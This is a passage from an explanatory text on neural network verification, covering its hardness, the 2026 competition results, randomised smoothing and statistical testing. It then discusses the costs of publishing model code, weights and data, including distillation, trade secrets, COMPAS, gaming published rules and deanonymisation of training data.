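No known method is fast for every network, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that one exists. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps any input in one given set to an output in another. Guy Katz and colleagues announced this in 2017, but their argument had gaps that Sälzer and Lange repaired. The result now appears as a standard theorem in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

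NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the proposal is a list saying which neurons are on, and a linear program checks it. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. To show this, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. The clause "a or b or c" becomes

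1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three literals is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. Extra neurons rule out fractional inputs. So a program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and therefore every problem in NP.

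Exact verification remains hard even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output, or with many layers that are each only four neurons wide, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the difficulty remains after small random changes to the weights, even with one hidden layer, so it isn't limited to networks with exceptional weights.

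Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether no counterexample exists is coNP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

All these theorems concern the worst case. They leave room for a verifier that is fast on most of the networks people actually train.

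### The Exponential Time Hypothesis after October 2026

NP-completeness doesn't establish how long verification must take. To bound the running time, theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of 1999, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT with m variables needs at least 2^(cm) steps, for some fixed c above 0. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used ETH to argue that the brute-force approach, which checks each region where the network is linear, is "essentially optimal". For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of up to n neurons, counting the output as a layer, its running time is roughly proportional to n^((ℓ − 1)d).

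In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis with AI-generated proofs. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's algorithm, presented in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also counts the solutions. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary 18-page proof.

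The argument that brute force is optimal for verification assumed ETH, so it no longer holds. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, so brute force may still be optimal. Someone might now find a much faster method, or prove the same limit from another assumption.

The refutation of ETH does not affect the NP-completeness result, which follows from the translation of 3-SAT into networks. Whether NP problems have polynomial-time algorithms remains open. Froese and colleagues also prove W[1]-hardness, which suggests that no algorithm can limit the faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to the number of inputs and stay polynomial in everything else. This conclusion depends on a separate unproved assumption, that W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithms. Because ETH implies that assumption, the refutation removes one argument for it but does not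 contradict it.

OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm will not make verifiers any faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything else. The algorithm also applies only to satisfiability problems, not to NP in general. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating verification would probably add too many as well, because it involves real-valued inputs and weights.

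### Results of the 2026 competition

Verifiers do far better in practice than the worst case suggests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

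The networks varied greatly in size and purpose:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice obeys ten safety rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives brightness changes of 1/255 |
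| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes to the image |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Label survives changes to one pixel, several or all |

Even VGGNet-16 has less than half a percent as many weights as Qwen3-32B. The parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, which depends heavily on the size of the input set. In some of the VGGNet-16 tasks, only one pixel can change. In another group of tasks, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

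Competitors proposed many of the tasks and voted on which ones belonged in the main track, so the 94% does not estimate how many real networks a verifier could handle. Some proposers had removed the easy cases, and the proposers of the vision transformer tasks had also removed images with counterexamples that a standard attack could find. SuperSimple, a baseline entry, only runs a standard search for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

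Proofs about image classifiers are easier to obtain if the developers trained the network with verification in mind. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks. One correctly labels 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its certified accuracy is 66.0%, the share of images for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the label is right and stays right under any change to the pixels of up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a version trained and verified with changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy falls to 57.2% and certified accuracy to 35.5%. Some of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy is due to limited computing time. A wider network labeled 85.4% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but on another 14.3% the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit.

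Verifiers are software and have bugs. The competition organisers counted one of the winner's results, and 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They would like every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding is harder to deal with. Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the software and the order of operations. An input very close to the limit can satisfy the specification on one machine and break it on another.

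### Guarantees from random noise

Verifiers that reason about each neuron slow down as networks grow. Randomised smoothing only has to run the network, so size matters much less. The program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. In effect, this vote is a new classifier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the vote comes out the same for every image within the distance

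R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. Distance means the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The theorem holds because moving the image slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For any network, this overlap limits how fast the winning label's share can fall as the image moves.

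With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could change a single value by more than half its range without changing the vote. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each could shift by only about 0.4 of a brightness step.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can try all the noisy copies. The program estimates p from a sample and uses a lower limit, chosen so that the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most, for example, one in 1,000. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer a different kind of probabilistic guarantee, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction.

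### Tasks without a specification

More computing power would leave fewer tasks unsettled, but people would still have to work out what to prove. Engineers could write rules for the collision-avoidance network because they understand how aircraft move. Other specifications in the competition set exact numerical requirements, such as that a worn part's predicted remaining life must fall in a given range, or that a larger input to a database program must give a larger output.

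A tumour has no such definition. A radiologist can label a scan, but nobody can write down which of all possible grids of pixel values show a tumour. If someone could, there would be little need to train a network. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore check robustness instead, meaning that the label must not change when the image changes slightly.

Robustness is much weaker than correctness. A network that outputs "no tumour" for every scan is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove this quickly. For the certified CIFAR-10 images, people supplied the correct labels, and the proof extends each label to nearby images. A new patient's scan has no label yet, so a verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer for every nearby scan, but not that the answer is right. The specification can also be wrong. If it allows changes large enough to erase a small tumour from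 the scan, the network's answer should change when the tumour is erased.

Language is harder still. The sentence classifier in the competition comes from the safeNLP benchmark, whose designers wanted guarantees about chatbots, including medical ones. They took sentences that the classifier should recognise, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated rewordings with the same meaning. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each version into a list of numbers. For each sentence, the designers then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all its versions. The specification requires the classifier to assign every point in that box to the right class.

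A proof of this covers the generated rewordings and everything between them. It doesn't cover Sentence-BERT itself or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box, and many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The property concerns a small filter that recognises certain kinds of sentence, so proving it doesn't show whether a chatbot's medical advice is good. Whether advice is good depends on the patient's circumstances and on medical facts, and no one has turned "good advice" into a condition on a network's output.

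Some specifications in the competition use a second network to express properties that people cannot write down. In one group of tasks, a network generates a picture of a car at a stated distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the two distances roughly agree, so the proof still succeeds if both networks make the same mistake.

In some fields it is easier to verify the answer than the network. The AI-generated refutations of ETH came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no one had to understand or verify the models that produced them. But a person still had to confirm that the Lean statement expressed the intended result. Szeider checked OpenAI's version and found that it did, with a slightly weaker running time.

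### What a run of successful tests proves

Testing doesn't need a general definition of a tumour. It needs a reliable verdict on each test case, which a hospital can get from biopsies. Suppose a network has an unknown failure rate p and passes n independent tests without a failure. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set it equal to 5% and solve for p, we get

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

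because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n. After 300 flawless tests the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Unlike most of the generalisation bounds in the previous section, the formula does not depend on the network's size, because training has finished before anyone collects the test cases.

The rule does require the tests to be independent, and 3,000 scans of 100 patients are not 3,000 independent tests. The future inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test cases. The retinal networks described earlier gave less reliable confidence levels on a new type of camera, and no number of tests on the old cameras would have ruled that out. The rule also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker can deliberately choose inputs on which the network fails.

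The XOR network shows how random testing differs from verification. Let both inputs range from 0.74 to 1, and require y to stay below 0.5 as before. The condition fails only in a small triangle next to the corner (0.74, 0.74), covering about 0.3% of the square. If we test 300 random points, there is a 41% chance of seeing no failure. We would then conclude, correctly, that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A verifier would immediately find the corner and return it as a counterexample, with y = 0.52. The test result may be good enough if sensor readings are spread evenly over the square, but only the verifier's result is useful if an opponent controls the sensors.

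It takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. Showing that it happens less than once in a million cases takes about three million tests without a failure, and showing that it happens less than once in a billion takes about three billion.

### Shorter proofs from explanations

Understanding a network can make a proof much shorter. Interval arithmetic failed on the square from 0.8 to 1, but the proof took only one line once we noticed that both neurons were on and that the output depended only on the sum of the inputs. Researchers have tried to shorten proofs in the same way using explanations from mechanistic interpretability.

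*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies how to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers read several numbers and return the largest. The most obvious way to prove a bound is to run the model on every possible input. If it reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are nearly 17 million inputs, and a fifth number would multiply that by 64. If a researcher finds that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, a proof can check those two facts separately and skip most of the combinations.

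*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance. A faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a shorter computation. A poor explanation should weaken the guarantee without making it false, because the program must prove whatever it returns. This helps guard against the plausible explanations that standard methods can produce even for untrained networks.

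The experiments supported the idea, since proofs built on more understanding needed less computation. But the models had only one layer and lacked the ordinary neurons that hold most of a language model's weights. The main obstacle was what the 2024 paper calls "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the remaining differences look like noise. A proof must cover the worst case, in which they all shift the output in the same direction. If 1,000 differences could each shift the output by 0.01 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10, though the typical total is only about 0.3 if their signs are random.

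The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Jacob Hilton works, aims for accurate estimates rather than worst-case guarantees. According to Eric in *ARC progress update*, ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the single goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights, without running the network.

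The average output of one neuron is easy to calculate. If the input z to max(0, z) follows a standard bell curve, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. The calculation becomes hard when thousands of neurons feed into one another. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for plain layered networks with random weights. When the layers are wide, the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas.

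Estimates calculated from a network's weights would be useful mainly for rare events. Sampling will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a billion inputs, unless someone runs the network billions of times. A calculation from the weights might reveal how the disaster could happen, and ARC hopes eventually to train models against such estimates. It has demonstrated both uses on a small scale.

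However, training gives a network structure that random networks lack. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of small trained models, includes one with just 432 parameters. ARC writes that it would consider matching random sampling on that model a major research breakthrough.

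## What developers lose when code, weights and data are public

Publishing a neural network may be expensive for its developer even if nobody understands the network or has verified it. Vilone and Longo's first objection to full visibility is that it prevents the creation of intellectual property. The reasoning is that publication ends a system's protection as a trade secret, so rivals can copy it for much less than it cost to develop. Developers therefore expect to earn less, and they develop less.

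Weller argued in one sentence, without evidence, that disclosure would remove developers' incentives and that this "may delay progress significantly". Weller was discussing software that governments use. Unlike most customers, a government can pay the whole cost of development in advance. If it does, the developer doesn't need to recover that cost from later sales.

For other customers, the effect depends on whether the model's income after copying would still cover its development cost. Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop and would bring in $150 million if its developer kept it secret. If copying halves that income, the project would lose $25 million and the company won't start it. But a model with the same development cost that would have brought in $300 million is still worth developing. Disclosure can therefore reduce development without preventing it, and how much depends on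 how cheaply rivals can copy and what else the developer has to sell.

### What patents, copyright and trade secrets cover

The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) lists three conditions for a trade secret in American law. The information must not be generally known, it must be valuable because the public doesn't know it, and its owner must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A company that posts its weights online no longer meets these conditions, so it loses trade secret protection for the weights, and it can't make them secret again.

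However, publication does not end the other two kinds of protection, copyright and patents. Copyright covers published books, and an inventor who wants a patent must publish how the invention works in return for the right to stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited time. If patents and copyright covered everything valuable in a model, its developer could publish all of it and still sue anyone who copied it.

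Copyright protects only the text of code, so a rival may not copy the code into its own product but may write new code that does the same thing. A patent could cover the method itself, and Katyal notes that software patents once encouraged companies to disclose their algorithms. But in *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) and *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court narrowed what software companies can patent, and Katyal thinks these decisions essentially ended patent protection for programs such as COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Trade secrecy became the default partly because copyright and patents offered such weak protection. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) gives another reason, which is that machine learning changes quickly, although patenting was also increasing, especially at Google.

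Katyal writes about algorithms and source code, but copyright and patent law fit weights even less well. American copyright law requires a human author, and an automatic procedure sets the weights, so it is doubtful that copyright covers them. A patent might cover a new way of training a network but not the weights it produces. Trade secret law can protect weights, provided they stay on machines that the company controls.

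The people who wrote the texts or took the photographs in a training set usually hold the copyright in them. The company that gathers them may hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement, but not in the facts they contain. It can still treat the collection as a trade secret, even if every item is public, because working out which items to include and how to clean them takes a lot of effort. Secrecy therefore matters most for the weights and the choice of data.

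Outsiders can't easily check a claim that code is a trade secret, because they would have to see the code to do so. Katyal mentions a New Jersey case, *State v. Chun*, about breathalyser software. When the supposedly proprietary code was disclosed, it consisted mainly of general algorithms that arguably weren't trade secrets.

### What a rival can do with each part

Code alone is often worth little to a rival, because the code that defines a network can be very short and the rival still needs the data, computing power and experience to train the network well. By contrast, the code for a ten-variable scoring formula may contain the whole product. Weller similarly argues that the public may not learn much from access to only the algorithms or only the data, because a machine learning system consists of both.

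With the weights, a rival can run the finished model immediately and adapt it to new uses, without paying for the training run or the failed experiments before it. But the rival can't learn from the weights how to make a better model. The training data helps more with that, since it shows which sources the developer chose and how it prepared them, though the rival must then pay for its own training run. A rival who has the code, weights and data can repeat the developer's work and improve on it.

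A rival can also learn a great deal from a model's outputs, which its developer has to reveal to sell anything. For example, someone who has never seen the weights of the three-neuron XOR network can submit the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s, record the answers, and build another network that gives the same ones. The new weights may be quite different, but this doesn't matter to a customer.

A rival can imitate a language model without access to its code, weights or data. It can send the model millions of prompts, record the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation. The prompts can't cover every possible text, the copy is imperfect, and the rival still needs a model to train.

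### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

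The agencies allege that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The companies also allegedly spread their requests over many providers so that no single one would notice, and collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies say that distillation made development much faster and cheaper, and that it is the core of the companies' strategy. They accept that it is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale, its targets and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

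Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers elsewhere use it too, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China is catching up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several reasons.

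Even if the smaller estimate is right, keeping weights secret protects less than the incentive argument assumes. Some of the value a developer would give up by publishing its model will be lost anyway once customers can use it. Trade secret law offers limited help because it generally lets a company study a product it obtained lawfully, so developers rely heavily on contractual terms of use.

Publication would still make copying much easier. A company that downloads the weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation. It doesn't need to collect billions of tokens, and nobody can stop it by closing its account.

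### Why some companies give their weights away

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have repeatedly published the weights of strong models, which suggests that publication doesn't remove the incentive to develop them. Competitors do benefit from these releases. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

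Companies that publish a model's weights usually withhold the training data and much of the code that prepared it. They may also withhold the weights of some models, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, one of its largest. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission first.

They also have other ways to earn money. Alibaba sells cloud computing, which customers can use to run the models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI charge for access to models on their own servers, which suits customers who don't want to buy the hardware. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. For companies like these, a free model can attract customers to a service that rivals can't copy by downloading the model.

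Similarly, in the rest of the software industry, many of the open-source projects with the most contributors have commercial backing, although competitors can use the results, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. De Laat agrees that a company can share its work and still prosper if it is better and faster than its competitors, but adds that few companies accept this view of innovation. Language model developers that publish their training data as well as their code and weights, such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, tend to be non-profits, which don't need to recover their costs from sales.

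So Vilone and Longo state the last step of the argument too strongly, but the open releases don't refute the weaker version. The companies chose what to publish and when, and they might have invested less if a law had required them to publish everything. Three of the companies best known for open weights are also on the American list. If the accusation is correct, their free models depend partly on the spending of companies that keep their models secret. Forcing those companies to publish could then reduce the supply of both kinds of model.

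Katyal cites Robert Bone's argument that secrecy also slows innovation, because companies unknowingly pay to repeat each other's research. Mark Lemley has replied that legal protection for secrets may encourage sharing, since companies that can sue can spend less on physically hiding them. We can't tell from these arguments how much less companies would develop under full disclosure, but they suggest that the reduction would differ between a company that sells access to a model and one that uses the model to sell something else.

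### COMPAS and the voting machines

Secrecy also harms the people a system assesses. Northpointe developed COMPAS in the late 1990s to help officials manage offenders' cases, but courts later began using it in sentencing. According to Katyal, it draws on 137 questions, including whether the offender's parents are divorced and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Northpointe would not disclose all the factors or how the program weighs them.

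Journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS by obtaining the scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checking who faced new charges within two years. The predictions were wrong almost 40% of the time. About 60% of the people with higher-risk scores did reoffend, and this share was the same for black and white defendants. But COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. ProPublica found this without the code, much as a rival can distil a model without its weights, but it needed thousands of cases and couldn't see which questions or weights caused the difference.

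Eric Loomis received an eleven-year sentence in Wisconsin from a judge who cited his high COMPAS score. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that nobody could test the program's validity while its code was secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis knew which factors COMPAS considered and could check that his own answers were accurate. Katyal objects that the court never addressed the fact that Loomis couldn't find out how much each answer counted. If a formula gives far too much weight to a person's high school grades, confirming that the grades are correct doesn't help that person.

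Northpointe may not have had much to lose by publishing its formula. The company said that there was "no secret sauce" in its work and that people just didn't understand it clearly. If so, a competitor would have learned little from the formula, and Loomis could have found out why he scored so high.

Katyal's other main example concerns Diebold Election Systems, a maker of electronic voting machines. In 2005, North Carolina required such companies to deposit their source code with an agent approved by the state's Board of Elections, though not to publish it. Diebold refused, fought the requirement in court and eventually left the state. After hackers broke into and manipulated Diebold machines in Leon County, Florida, the company described the break-ins as possible violations of its licences and intellectual property rights. An election official there complained that the company wasn't engaging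 with how to make elections safer.

Computer security experts have mostly rejected secrecy as a main line of defence, though some people defend it on the ground that attackers can't exploit what they can't see. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the whole system. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, but attackers can still find a hidden flaw, and fewer people can report it. Drawing on the security expert Bruce Schneier, they add that openness improves security only if people study the code for flaws and developers fix them promptly.

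### When people can game a published rule

If rivals copy a system, its developer loses an advantage over them, but the system works as well as before. Disclosure can also let people game the system, which makes it less accurate. If tax evaders learn that large charitable donations attract an audit, they can stop donating and continue to evade tax. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore keeps both its formula for selecting audits and each taxpayer's score secret. Police forces, banks and insurers have made similar arguments for secrecy.

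Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this danger is real but much narrower than such organisations suggest. It requires several conditions to hold together:

- The rule relies on a loose proxy, meaning a stand-in that is only weakly connected to what the decision maker wants to know.
- People can change the proxy without changing the thing it stands for, at a cost that is lower than the benefit of a better decision.
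- They know enough about how the rule combines its inputs to choose the right changes.
- The resulting decision is worse than the one they would otherwise have received.

Often at least one of these conditions fails. A short applicant who learns that an employer prefers tall people for stacking shelves can't grow taller. A drug smuggler who learns that buying a plane ticket at the last minute with cash looks suspicious could book early with a credit card, but that would leave a trail and might not fit how smuggling works. And a borrower who starts paying bills on time because credit scores reward it has become a better borrower, so the lender isn't harmed.

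Cofone and Strandburg also think that complex models are hard to game, because a person may have to change many inputs in a coordinated way. This is less reassuring if the weights are public, because a computer can then repeat the calculation behind a heat-map to search for a combination of small changes that produces the desired answer. The protection then depends on whether people can make those changes, which is easier for a spammer who can rewrite every word of an email than for a mortgage applicant who can't freely choose their income.

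When gaming succeeds, it can do more damage to a program than to a human decision maker. An interviewer may notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop paying attention to suits, but a program keeps giving the same score for the same input until someone modifies it. One published weakness can also affect every decision the program makes.

Organisations can also reduce gaming by choosing better proxies for the qualities they want. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a software company that screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. Anyone who learned this could subscribe. If the company used grades in programming courses instead, it could publish the rule, because the easiest way to get good grades is to learn to program. They suspect some organisations cite gaming to avoid admitting how weak their proxies are, or because secrecy hides bias and spares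 them from justifying their decisions.

### A firm that profits from publishing its rule

A firm may even earn more after people start to game its rule. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a mathematical model of hiring. A firm pays a fixed wage and wants talented workers, but it can't observe talent directly. It can see whether applicants have a good education, which makes anyone more productive and costs talented people less to acquire. It can also see a second feature, such as wearing glasses, which has no effect on the work but is more common among talented people. Anyone can fake this feature at almost no cost.

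If a firm keeps its rule secret, applicants know that education counts but can't guess that glasses do. If it publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses and the feature becomes useless, so publishing seems only to hurt the firm.

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are talented. Of the talented applicants, 40 wear glasses, as do 10 of the others. The wage is 10. A talented worker produces 16 and any other worker produces 0. A degree adds 4 to either worker's output. Getting a degree costs a talented applicant 6 and anyone else 12.

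Under the secret rule, a talented applicant without a degree has an 80% chance of a job that pays 10, which is worth 8 on average. A degree would make the job certain but leave only 10 − 6 = 4, so talented people don't study, and neither do the others. The firm hires the 50 people with glasses and makes a profit of 40 × 16 − 50 × 10 = 140.

Once the rule is public and everyone wears glasses, the firm hires only people with degrees. Talented applicants now study because they would gain 4, while the others don't because they would lose 2. The firm hires exactly the 50 talented people, each of whom now produces 20, and its profit rises to 50 × (20 − 10) = 500.

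The result depends on what a degree costs:

| Cost of a degree for talented applicants | Cost for others | Profit with secret rule | Profit with public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | 12 | 140 | 500 |
| 6 | 9 | 140 | 200 |
| 11 | 12 | 140 | 0 |

When a degree costs talented people only 1, they study anyway and the firm doesn't need the glasses. When it costs the others 9, everyone studies under the public rule and the firm hires them all. It can no longer tell who is talented and gains only because degrees make everyone more productive. If a degree added 3 instead of 4, the profit would be 100 and the firm should keep its rule secret. In the last case, nobody studies, the firm has lost its only clue to who is talented, and it hires no one because an average applicant produces less than the wage.

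Wang and colleagues also find that publishing the rule can benefit the firm in more situations when the fakeable feature is a good predictor. While the rule is secret, talented people can rely on that feature and have little reason to study. But if the firm gains only from higher productivity, education also has to raise productivity more to make up for losing a better predictor.

Applicants often lose when the firm gains. In the second row of the table, publication reduces a talented applicant's expected benefit from 8 to 4 and other applicants' from 2 to 0. Both sides can also gain, for instance when a degree is cheap enough and everyone gets hired.

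The model is a calculation, not a study of real firms, and it assumes that the firm has something like education for people to invest in, which some organisations lack. If a tax agency's warning signs all resemble the glasses, publishing them wouldn't encourage anyone to become more honest, and the agency would be in much the same position as the firm in the last row.

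## What disclosure reveals about people in the training data

Vilone and Longo's second objection to full visibility is that the training data may contain personal information, so publishing it would invade people's privacy. A developer can expose people even without publishing the data, because a trained network's weights can retain parts of its training examples, and the explanation of a single decision can hint at whether a particular person's record was among them.

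### Why removing names is not enough

A developer who wants to publish records about people will usually delete the names first, but the remaining details may still single someone out. Take a postal area with 8,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. With about 29,200 possible birth dates and two sexes, there are 58,400 combinations. The chance that none of a resident's 7,999 neighbours has the same combination is

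(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

So about 87% of the residents are the only person in the area with their birth date and sex. Anyone who has a second list that includes names, such as an electoral roll, can put the names back. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, recall Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postal code, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of the American population. (The exact match is partly luck, since real postal areas vary in size.)

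Deleting birth dates as well may not help, because almost any detailed record can also identify a person. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber could easily find their record. They compared the data with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, which let them identify known users and uncover their apparent political preferences. Hall and colleagues mention similar cases involving AOL and population registers. Organisations became more careful afterwards, but nobody could take back the data that was already public.

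Until recently, this kind of matching required either neat tables or many hours of an investigator's time, which partly protected people who appeared only in ordinary text. Language models can now do it quickly and cheaply. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work, and used a language model with web search to match six of them to specific publications, some of which were theses with only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

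Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no other action.

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the same interviews. It named 11 people, apparently nine of them correctly, and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers could judge the matches only by hand, so these numbers are uncertain. They also ran a larger test with known answers, using 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked the system who each person was. It identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly. These users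 weren't trying to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for users who try to stay anonymous.

Training data often contains personal information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that an audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public training set of 12.8 billion images with text, found such information. Releasing a training set makes personal information harder to remove, even if all of it was already online. People can delete a web page or ask its owner to do so, but neither step removes the copies in a dataset that thousands of others have downloaded.

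### What the weights retain

A developer can publish a model's weights and keep the training data private, but the model may have memorised some of the data, so someone could recover particular examples from the weights. To measure memorisation in a language model, researchers give it the beginning of a training passage and calculate the probability that it will continue with the exact original words. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 90% probability will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

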